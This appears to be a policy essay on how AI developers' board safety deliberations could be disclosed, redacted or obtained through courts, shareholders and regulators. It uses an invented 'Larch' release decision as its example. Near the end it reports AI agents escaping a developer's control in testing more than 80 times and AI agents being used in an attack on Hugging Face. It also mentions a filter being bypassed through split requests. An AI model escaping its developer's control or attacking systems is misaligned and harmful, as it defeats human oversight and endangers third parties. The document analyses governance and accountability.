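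Displacement seems a greater danger on a small board than at the Fed. Federal law tries to make many public bodies decide in formal meetings, and the FOMC follows a similar policy, though the law's rules don't bind it. The FOMC's nineteen participants, spread across a dozen cities, also can't easily settle a matter in private, while the two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee could do it with one phone call. A full transcript of that committee's meetings might contain no real discussion. A board that meets rarely has even more reason to settle things between meetings, and it may do so whether or not anyone publishes the record. OpenAI's directors evidently did much of their work on Altman's dismissal outside formal meetings, when they had no reason to expect a published transcript.

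The Fed studies also offer little evidence about the people who brief the committee, since the main results concern its members. At an AI developer, the people who brief the board may matter more than the directors. If the engineer who tells the Larch committee that a filter misses 9 in 100 split requests expected a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer to read her slide, she might instead write that the filter's performance was "within the expected range". The directors could then prepare thoroughly and speak frankly but still never learn about the gap.

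## What security and competition give reason to withhold

The engineer who briefs the Larch committee has good reason to keep her slide private, because a criminal who read it before the repair would know how to get past the filter. Other items in a board's papers could help a rival, and many would help neither criminals nor rivals. Some of the sensitive items lose their value within a month, while others may need protecting for decades.

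### Secrets that help an attacker

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and the public later, because anyone who learns of the flaw before the maker fixes it can use it to attack the program's users. The danger lasts until users install the fix, which may take a hospital weeks or months.

Boards may see more and more of these flaws. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a published lecture in which the author speaks for himself, describes critical flaws that advanced AI systems had found in the internet's core infrastructure. Some people were calling the disclosure of these flaws "Black October". If models keep finding flaws at such a rate, a safety committee's papers might always include a few that nobody has repaired, even though each one soon stops being secret. It would then make more sense to set a release date for each item than for the whole record.

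The case for withholding details of dangerous capabilities varies more. Larch's score of 31 out of 50 on hacking tasks doesn't help anyone complete one, but a description of the prompts and tools that testers used might. Hacking methods become much less useful as software makers repair the flaws, but instructions for making a virus more contagious could stay dangerous indefinitely, because nobody can repair the human body in the same way. Some of the relevant work can't be public at all. OpenAI notes in its Frontier Governance Framework that nobody can fully study a model's use in nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

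A weakness in a safeguard usually matters until the developer fixes it, which takes about four weeks for Larch's filter. But the same trick may work on other companies' models, so the developer should warn those companies before publishing. The trick may also work on the developer's next model if engineers fixed only the particular case.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't take the copy back. Details of how a company stores its weights therefore stay sensitive as long as it uses the same systems. General descriptions seem much safer. OpenAI discloses that it encrypts its weights, logs access to them and uses controls such as approval by several people. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic has disclosed that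 it found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems. That number gives outsiders some idea of the company's effort, but a list of the problems still open would help attackers break in.

### Secrets that help a rival

A competitor that knows a launch date can bring forward its own launch or cut its prices the week before. The date loses nearly all its value after the launch. Plans for computing power stay sensitive for longer because developers sign contracts for chips and data centres years ahead. A supplier who knew the plans could also demand a higher price.

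It is harder to tell when training methods no longer need to be secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that researchers have often missed simple insights for years. If so, one sentence in a board paper about why a training run went well could save a rival months of work. That sentence would lose its value once rivals found the method themselves, but the developer might never know when that happened. Directors deciding on a release may not need such details, though, and managers could often leave them out of the papers.

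A developer that admits to doubts while its rivals stay silent can lose sales to them. Suppose a hospital is choosing between Larch and a competing model, and thinks each has a 50% chance of a serious gap in its filters. Larch's developer then discloses its gap. The hospital's estimate for Larch rises to 100% while its estimate for the competitor stays at 50%, so Larch loses the sale, even though the competitor's gap may be larger. A more suspicious hospital would count the silence against the competitor, but only if it believed the competitor had tested for the gap and found something.

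Developers say that caution puts them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says that the company's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". It adds that OpenAI increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably used up much of the company's lead of several months.

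Both statements concern the cost of waiting, which a company would bear even if it told nobody. Publishing the reasons might add to that cost by alarming customers or letting rivals know they had time to catch up. It might also reduce it, if customers preferred a careful supplier. OpenAI gave no figure for either effect.

OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity measurements is better evidence that disclosure itself can hurt a developer's competitive position. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. The company uses it to track pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text. Pachocki reported log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand",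 but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this.

Readers quickly drew conclusions that a rival could use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, inferred that pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training and from larger changes such as reasoning models. He also saw that pretraining had begun to improve again with GPT-5.3. A competitor deciding where to put its researchers would want to know both, so OpenAI's claim that the figures were sensitive is believable.

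### What rivals may tell each other

A developer could avoid being the only one to reveal doubts by agreeing with its competitors to disclose doubts or delay models together, but American antitrust law limits such agreements. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a joint commitment to slow development could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such a commitment. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, reports similar fears among American specialists in competition law.

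The antitrust risk of a conversation between competitors depends heavily on its subject. In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that reports of misuse, weaknesses in models and ways to defend them are similar. Discussing release timing, capabilities or investment in training is riskier, because competitors could use that information to limit what they offer customers. Larch's developer could probably warn its rival about split requests, but offering to hold Larch back for four weeks if the rival also waited would be much riskier.

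American officials have mostly replied that existing law already allows for safety work. After Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said people should be deeply suspicious of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

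A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. The department relaunched this service in July 2026, but in August it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, 2026). Official guidance also doesn't stop private parties from suing. A lawsuit reported in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The accusation is unproven, but it gives company lawyers a reason to worry about any board paper that mentions a rival's plans.

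The antitrust problem is narrower for public disclosure. A company that publishes a finished decision informs its customers as well as its rivals, and the decision can no longer depend on how rivals respond. A published plan to delay "if others do the same" looks much more like an offer to those rivals. Antitrust law therefore gives a board some reason to withhold conditional plans, but little reason to withhold decisions it has already made. Anthropic may find this distinction awkward to apply, because the Risk Reports its directors must approve are the ones that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors.

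### Sorting the Larch record

The table below sorts the invented record by these considerations. A "cleared reader" is someone outside the company, such as a regulator or auditor, who has the company's permission to read the material and a duty to keep it secret. Most items belong in more than one column.

| Item | Publish now | Publish later | Show only to a cleared reader | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
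| Evaluation scores | Both scores and the threshold | Nothing further | Test tasks and the methods testers used | Nothing |
| Unpatched vulnerability | That Larch found a serious flaw and the program's maker knows | The program and the flaw, after users have had time to install the repair | Full details until then | Any working attack code |
| Safeguards gap | That the filter had a known gap at release | The miss rate and the use of split requests, after the repair | The same details until then | Nothing |
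| Rival's expected launch date | That directors discussed competition | The date, after the rival's launch | How the sales team learned it | The customer's name |
| Legal advice | That the committee received it | Nothing | Nothing | The advice |
| Directors' questions | That outside testers examined an older version | Nothing further | The cost of a month's delay and the time needed to switch Larch off | Nothing |
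| Vote | Three to one | Directors' names | Names until then | Nothing |
| Dissenter's reasons | An edited version | The full version | The full version until then | Nothing |
| Release conditions | Identity checks and weekly reports on misuse | The target for the filter, after the repair | The weekly misuse figures | Nothing |

Security and competition explain most of this sorting, but not the delay in naming directors, which is meant to reduce the danger, described earlier, that they will hide warnings to protect their reputations. The legal advice is also an exception, because directors need frank advice and publishing it could weaken the company's right to keep it out of court.

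The company would not need to keep the most dangerous secrets in the record for long. The rival's launch and both repairs are due within five weeks. If hospitals then took another two months to install the repair, the company could publish nearly everything in the "later" column within about four months. The Federal Reserve waits five years before publishing its transcripts. That delay would be far longer than necessary for this record, but much too short for instructions that could help someone make a virus.

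If publication waits for a repair, a company that repairs the filter slowly also keeps its secret longer. The cleared reader would need to know the promised date and, once it passed, ask what happened.

### When a reason survives editing

The specimen minutes omitted the vote, although a vote is the easiest part of a deliberation to separate from sensitive facts. A count of three to one contains no technical information, and the most a rival could learn from it is that one member disagreed.

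Reasons take more work. The company could publish the Larch dissent in this form:

> One director voted against release. She thought the company could remove a known weakness if it waited, and that competition was the only reason anyone had given for not waiting.

An attacker learns very little from a statement that a filter has "a known weakness", and a reader can still understand what the directors disagreed about. But the reader can't tell how bad the weakness was, because the phrase fits both a filter that misses 1 request in 1,000 and one that misses 40 in 100. The company could add that the miss rate was above its own limit for unrestricted release, or a cleared reader could confirm that the description was fair.

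Editing out a sensitive fact doesn't work when that fact is the whole reason for a vote. Suppose a director objected because Larch had explained a particular step in making a virus more contagious. Without the step, the public would learn only that a director had a biological concern, and couldn't tell whether it was trivial or decisive. The honest course is then to publish the vote, admit that the reason is missing, and let a cleared reader judge the reason. Vague reassurance would be worse, because people might mistake it for an explanation.

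Facts that are harmless separately can also be revealing when combined. If the company announces that a filter has a gap and that only verified customers may use Larch's coding tools, an attacker can guess where the gap is. An unsigned dissent on a small committee can similarly reveal who wrote it. If the two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee disagreed about a release, colleagues would know who had objected, and an outsider would have an even chance of guessing correctly.

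### California's rule on redaction

California already has a rule for this kind of editing. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. A developer may redact these documents where this is necessary to protect:

- its own trade secrets
- its own cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

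The developer may also redact what it must to comply with federal or state law. It may not redact a passage out of embarrassment or fear of losing customers, unless the passage also contains a trade secret.

The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the underlying concern allows. "We removed the name of a program with an unrepaired flaw, to protect public safety" would presumably be enough. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but the law doesn't require it to publish a redacted passage once the reason for removing it no longer applies.

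The rule covers only documents that developers publish to comply with that section of the law. It doesn't require a company to keep or publish board minutes, though a board that chose to publish them could use the same method. Martinez (2025) points out that developers often hold other companies' confidential information under non-disclosure agreements, but a promise in a contract is not among the permitted grounds for withholding it. The trade-secret ground refers to the developer's own secrets, so a partner's secret would have to qualify under some other law. A board that used the method for its minutes would face the same problem.

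Applied to Larch, the rule would protect the file-transfer flaw from disclosure on grounds of public safety, and probably the details of the filter. The rival's launch date is a harder case because it is the rival's secret and the developer learned it from a customer. The rule would not obviously protect the vote or the age of the version that outsiders tested.

The rule's weakness is that the developer decides what is "necessary" before anyone else sees the text. The law firm ZwillGen advises companies not to redact so much that the disclosure loses its value. The law also discourages excessive redaction to some extent, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that published a reassuring test result but removed the warning attached to it might break that prohibition, even if the warning on its own was a legitimate secret.

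### Is the secret dangerous or embarrassing?

Developers have published a good deal of sensitive material without any obvious disaster. In August, while still testing Astra before its release, OpenAI warned that the model might reach the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, reports that the company also outlined its response, including tighter limits on the model's network access and stronger protection for its weights.

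Anthropic disclosed in November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Companies say they must hide similar schedules. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay, but there was no sign of a sell-off.

These cases are limited evidence against secrecy, because companies choose what to publish and presumably choose disclosures they expect to survive. Some harm could also go unnoticed. A rival that learned something from OpenAI's perplexity figures would have no reason to announce it, and the damage might take a year to appear. Customers might also leave without any news coverage.

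Still, the disclosures weaken any claim that a developer can never reveal a doubt or a delay. They also make the two companies look careful, because they describe pauses, repairs and restraint. No published example has turned up of either company disclosing that its directors had split over a release or accepted a risk that staff wanted to remove. Such a disclosure might contain no more technical detail than the August announcement about Astra. If a company publishes the flattering part of its deliberations and cites security as the reason for withholding the rest, outsiders have reason to suspect that it is also protecting its reputation.

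A developer's reputation sometimes deserves protection. A journalist who reads that Larch's filter misses 9 in 100 split requests may not know that other filters miss 20, and the resulting story could hurt the reputation of the developer that measured the problem most carefully. That is a good reason to publish the number with a comparison, or to wait until one exists, but not to withhold the number permanently.

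The best test of a company's stated reason for secrecy is probably whether it discloses the information once that reason no longer applies. Larch's developer can fairly refuse to describe the gap in the first month. But if it has fixed the filter and is still keeping the description secret a year later, the danger to hospitals no longer explains the secrecy.

### Would common rules remove the competitive objection?

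OpenAI argued in its November essay that shared standards would let developers exercise caution without putting themselves at a disadvantage. The argument is largely right about disclosing doubts. In the hospital example, the developer that disclosed was at a disadvantage because it was the only one to do so. If both developers had to report the gaps in their filters, the hospital could compare them, and the developer with the smaller gap would benefit from having found and measured it.

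The comparison works only if both companies measure the same thing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that outsiders can't check OpenAI's perplexity figures, because the company calculated them on its own internal code. Pachocki acknowledged that developers use different training data and test sets, and that the measure misses gains from reasoning. Microsoft's AI chief agreed that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

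Even so, Microsoft seems to have responded to OpenAI's disclosure by making its own. *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, a Japanese article on the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for one of its models on the same test data. One response from a company that already supported the idea is weak evidence, but it suggests that other developers may follow the first to disclose.

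Facts about board decisions would be easier to compare across developers than perplexity. Developers could each report how many releases their directors reviewed, how many they delayed and how often they disagreed, without first having to agree on how to measure intelligence.

Common rules would do less to reduce the competitive harm of publishing training methods and compute plans. If every developer had to publish its methods, the one with the best methods would lose the most, and companies not covered by the rule would learn from them all without publishing their own. Smaller competitors also worry about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a small group of commercially aligned companies write them under an antitrust waiver. Publishing an unrepaired flaw would be unsafe even under a common rule.

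Who makes the rule also matters. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on standards, but did not specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke them. Amodei wants a law under which government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. A law requiring disclosure has the further advantage that each company could comply without negotiating with its rivals over what to reveal. It could also cover only decisions already made, so that companies didn't use the published records to coordinate future launches.

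A company could still gain by redacting more than its rivals. If Larch's developer published its miss rate and the competitor redacted its own, claiming that publication would threaten public safety, the hospital could not compare the two. Only someone who had read both unredacted documents could tell whether the competitor's reason was genuine.

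## How courts, shareholders and investigators obtain board records

A developer chooses what to redact from the documents it publishes, but it can't always keep the originals private. American law gives shareholders, opponents in a lawsuit and government investigators ways to obtain board records against a company's wishes. These usually require a dispute or some sign of wrongdoing, so outsiders learn most about deliberations that ended badly, and a committee that made good decisions would probably never have to disclose how it made them.

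### The duty to watch for critical risks

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, like most large American companies, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties. If directors inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and act in good faith, a Delaware judge will normally leave their business decision alone, even if it turns out terribly. The three Larch directors who voted for release could probably rely on this protection, even though a colleague had warned them against releasing.

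Directors have less protection if they never paid attention to a risk. In a 1996 case about the health-care company Caremark, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in corporate disputes, described a duty of oversight. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. The judge thought such claims were possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

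For two decades shareholders nearly always lost such cases. Then, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Leo Strine (2019), chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, revived a claim against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. Blue Bell's products had caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The company recalled everything it made, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers.

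The board's own records were central to the case. According to Mondaq, the shareholder alleged that increasingly serious faults in Blue Bell's food safety controls had come to light before the outbreak, yet there was no record that the board discussed them. Managers reported to the directors on "operational issues" but decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, the court held that reporting at management's discretion was not enough for a risk so critical to the business. Directors must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up a reasonable board-level monitoring system, according to the ruling (quoted in Jones Day, 2019). Blue Bell was privately held, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes, so the duty doesn't depend on a stock-market listing.

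We found no ruling that applies this duty to an AI developer's safety decisions. A company that publishes a policy on catastrophic risks would struggle to argue that those risks are not critical to its business. Anthropic's policy requires its executives to send each Risk Report to the board, the kind of mandatory reporting that Blue Bell lacked. Directors might find it harder to defend a release that happened between two reports if nobody had told them about it.

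The duty is still weak. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into customers' systems. The shareholders alleged that the full board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The judge considered this poor oversight but didn't find bad faith, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law. An AI developer could offer a similar defence after a disaster, although new safety laws in California and Europe impose more specific duties that it might have broken.

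### What Boeing's records revealed

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing's shareholders suspected that the directors had neglected safety, and they used their right to inspect the company's records before suing. Boeing produced more than 44,000 documents.

The shareholders based their complaint on those documents, and the judge drew on the complaint in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). No board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk but concentrated on financial risk. The full board did not discuss safety regularly, and no rule required managers to report on it. Managers knew of some warning signs that never reached the directors.

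The directors first met to discuss the Lion Air crash nearly four weeks later, on an optional telephone call. In February 2019 they formally decided to delay any investigation of their own. The judge found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure described in *Caremark*. As The D&O Diary (2021) summarises the ruling, the board had set up no way to oversee safety before the first crash, and then ignored red flags before the second.

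The documents also contradicted what Boeing had told the public. In 2019 the lead director, David Calhoun, said in interviews that the board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the aircraft. The judge described his account as false, based on the record before her. Without the internal documents, a reader would have had little reason to doubt him, which illustrates the danger, mentioned earlier, of relying on a company's own stated reasons.

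Delaware judges also draw inferences from what board records omit. They reason that a company will hand over any document that helps its directors, so if the documents contain no discussion of safety, the board probably never discussed it. That inference is sensible for a topic the board should have raised at every meeting, but less reliable for a single conversation, which the secretary may have left out of the minutes.

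At that stage the judge had to assume that the shareholders' well-supported allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the directors were liable. But her ruling gave the public a detailed account of the board's conduct, about two and a half years after the second crash. The case settled before trial for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. Insurers paid the settlement, and the money went to Boeing because shareholders in such a case sue on the company's behalf. The families of the dead had to bring their own lawsuits.

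### What shareholders may inspect

The right that Boeing's shareholders used comes from Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. A shareholder with a stake of any size may demand certain records, but must state a proper purpose under oath. Investigating possible wrongdoing qualifies if the shareholder has what courts call a "credible basis" to suspect it, but curiosity about how directors voted does not. The standard is low, and a public report of a serious incident might provide much of that basis.

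Because Anthropic is listed on the stock market, anyone can now acquire this right by buying a share. But shareholders generally can't sue over events from before they bought their shares, so a new investor would have trouble demanding the records of an earlier release.

Shareholders' right to inspect company records once covered mainly formal documents such as minutes, but courts gradually extended it to emails and texts, some of them many years old (Cooley, 2025). Companies complained about the cost, and in March 2025 Delaware's legislature restricted inspection to a fixed list of records, with nine categories by Reed Smith's count. Three are especially useful for studying a safety decision: minutes of board and committee meetings, materials that directors received, and questionnaires in which directors describe their independence and possible conflicts.

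The company may remove irrelevant passages and require the shareholder to keep the rest confidential (Goodwin, 2025). Under those terms, a shareholder who obtained the Larch papers could read the engineer's figure for the filter but not post it online. The public would normally learn the figure only if a lawsuit followed and the judge allowed it to appear in the filings.

The 2025 law lets a court order a company to produce records beyond the list in two situations. If the company lacks minutes or certain other required records, the court may order it to produce a "functional equivalent", meaning other documents with substantially the same information. Otherwise, the shareholder must show a compelling need for further records and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential to the stated purpose.

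Reed Smith's article covers *Moran v. Unation*, the December 2025 ruling that first interpreted these tests. Robert Moran, a former chief executive of Unation and its largest outside shareholder, suspected mismanagement at the company, which runs a platform for finding events. Unation rejected his demand for records, threatened to bring claims against him and then failed to appear in court. The judge awarded him the standard records, along with tax returns and other papers as equivalents of missing financial statements. The judge also refused to let a company limit what it must produce by ignoring the case.

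A developer whose safety committee kept no minutes might therefore have to hand over the chair's emails summarising a meeting. If the committee kept even three-line minutes, a shareholder who wanted the emails would probably have to pass the harder test of compelling need, because those lines still count as minutes.

In February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the 2025 law against a challenge, according to *Del. Supreme Court OKs Disputed Corporate Law Rework* (Montgomery, 2026). The court later split 3–2 over how judges should evaluate inspection demands. The title of the law firm Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility In Section 220 Actions* (2026) suggests that the firm saw some new leeway in that decision. Shareholders are still unlikely to be able to search directors' emails routinely. According to Morris James (2026), informal materials were the exception even under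 the old statute.

Investors in OpenAI's PBC can demand its records, but the SSC's minutes belong to the Foundation, which has no shareholders, so investors would probably see only the papers that also went to the PBC's board. Anthropic's safety and risk committee is part of the company's board, so its minutes are on the law's list, though the LTBT's internal records probably are not. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so its shareholders depend on Texas law.

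### Statements to stockholders and the market

Delaware law also requires a public benefit corporation to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years, without waiting for a demand, on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of how well the company did.

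The board chooses the standards, and the law doesn't require an outside check or publication unless the company's charter or bylaws do. (OpenAI has gone further by agreeing to publish an annual report.) A developer could measure itself by the number of patients its models helped diagnose and never mention a disputed release. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) similarly thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

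In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately put financial interest ahead of the public good when the two conflict. That is a strong claim, given that the companies have at times delayed their own models. A benefit statement would help to test it if it listed the occasions when directors gave up revenue to reduce a risk and those when they declined to.

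Stockholders who think directors failed to balance the interests properly can sue, but the Delaware statute requires them to hold together at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. Several ordinary investors could reach $2 million between them. The threshold for outside shareholders to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement is far higher, about $100 billion by the earlier estimate.

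American companies listed on a stock market must also file quarterly and annual reports, disclose certain important events within days and describe their boards in proxy statements. They don't have to publish everything investors would like to know, because securities law mainly forbids false statements and half-truths. Larch's developer could usually keep the three-to-one vote private if it said nothing about its committee. But if it told investors that its directors were satisfied with the safeguards, leaving out the dissent and the known gap might mislead them. This risk gives lawyers a reason to keep public descriptions of a board vague.

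Regulation FD, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000, forbids a listed company from giving important unpublished information to analysts, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, without also giving it to the public. The company must publish the information at the same time if the disclosure was deliberate, and promptly afterwards if it was accidental. A director of Anthropic could not safely tell a large investor in private that the board was about to delay a model.

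The rule doesn't cover disclosures to someone who has expressly agreed to keep the information confidential, so it wouldn't stop a developer from showing board papers to an outside assessor on those terms. But it does make sharing information informally riskier. According to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026), OpenAI confidentially filed papers for a share sale in June, so these duties may soon apply to it too.

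### Discovery in *Musk v. Altman*

Someone who owns no shares can still obtain board records by suing. In discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which the sides exchange evidence, each side can question witnesses under oath and demand relevant documents from the other, including emails, drafts and text messages as well as formal papers. Directors who hold the real discussion outside the boardroom avoid a transcript, but a lawyer can still ask them what they said, even in a phone call the night before a vote.

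The public learned of Kolter's two requests for delay and Sutskever's memorandum about Altman through *Musk v. Altman*. Kolter and Sutskever had not volunteered this information. The lawsuit concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission and its founders' promises, not whether any particular model was safe to release, so the lawyers may have had little reason to ask Kolter which models his committee delayed. Discovery gives outsiders the facts the parties need to win, which can be quite different from those the public needs to judge a safety decision.

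Most documents the parties exchange never appear in a public filing or at trial, and courts commonly issue protective orders that limit who may read trade secrets and other sensitive material. If the parties settle early, the public may see almost nothing. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), Rachael Myrow, who covers Silicon Valley for the broadcaster KQED, made this point about the lawsuits she follows.

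Legal advice has stronger protection. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice, and it would protect the Larch lawyer's opinion on liability. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the company couldn't hide the filter's miss rate by copying the lawyer on the engineer's email. The lawyer's presence at the meeting doesn't make the whole discussion privileged either. Delaware courts occasionally let shareholders see privileged material when they have an especially good reason and no other way to get the information.

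Developers can use discovery too. In the same litigation, OpenAI sent subpoenas to organisations that had criticised its restructuring, as described in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said OpenAI demanded his communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees, which he called intimidation. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project reported a nearly identical demand covering journalists.

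Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the case and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Joshua Achiam, then the company's head of mission alignment, publicly said the tactic "doesn't seem great". Whatever OpenAI's motive, a small organisation thinking of joining a legal dispute over board records now has to budget for its own lawyers.

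### Demands from government

Government investigators can demand records before they sue anyone. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing a person familiar with the matter, that each was more than 50 pages. The agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to send demands to other AI organisations. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News.

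The investigation concerns possible violations of consumer protection law, so the FTC is likely to examine whether the companies misled their customers. Board papers could help to establish this, for example by showing that directors were reading about repeated escapes while the company advertised strict controls. No report indicates whether the demands cover board minutes. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and the FTC needs a court order to enforce one. The agency generally keeps what it receives confidential, so the public may learn nothing until there is a lawsuit or a settlement.

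Curi also reported that the FTC plans to compel executives to testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes this as testimony before Congress, but Curi's report doesn't mention Congress, and the FTC normally takes testimony itself.

A letter from a senator has no legal force, although a company may find it unwise to ignore one. Five senators wrote to OpenAI in July 2024 with questions about its safety commitments. Companies usually answer such letters with replies carefully drafted by lawyers, and rarely attach minutes. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena and may publish what it obtains. Board papers are therefore more likely to become public through a congressional subpoena than through an FTC demand, and dangerous details in them are perhaps less likely to stay secret.

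In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about its business practices and their effects on users. Lyn lists subjects ranging from advertising and health data to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded accountability from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Myrow adds that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack. A preservation demand does not itself require disclosure, but a company that deletes relevant messages after receiving one can face serious penalties in court.

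The table below shows roughly what each route could obtain if Larch were released and criminals then used it against a hospital.

| Part of the record | Shareholder inspection | Discovery in a lawsuit | Government demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's minutes | Yes, with irrelevant parts removed | Yes | Yes |
| Test results in the directors' papers | Yes, usually under a duty of confidentiality | Yes, usually under a protective order | Yes, and investigators usually keep them confidential |
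| Engineers' emails about the filter | Only with a compelling need | Yes, if relevant | Yes, if within the scope of the investigation |
| The chief lawyer's advice | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| A phone call between two directors | No | Through questions under oath | Through testimony |

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that a company and a government can disagree about whether a subpoena has been answered. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as one step in a wider investigation of security incidents at the company.

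On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that it misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a whole community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he is seeking remedies including court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

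Investigations can also bring out figures on safety incidents. The state says OpenAI admitted to state investigators that agents had escaped the company's control in testing more than 80 times. IBTimes UK points out that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta considers most of OpenAI's other answers inadequate. The complaint describes them as "just a smattering" of public information, along with blog posts and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders, according to the Vanguard, citing CyberScoop. His office says the scope of the problem isn't fully known because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

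OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Myrow that the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. In a statement to the Associated Press, he called the company's effort "extensive and transparent" and cited its technical and independent reports. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, Associated Press, 2026).

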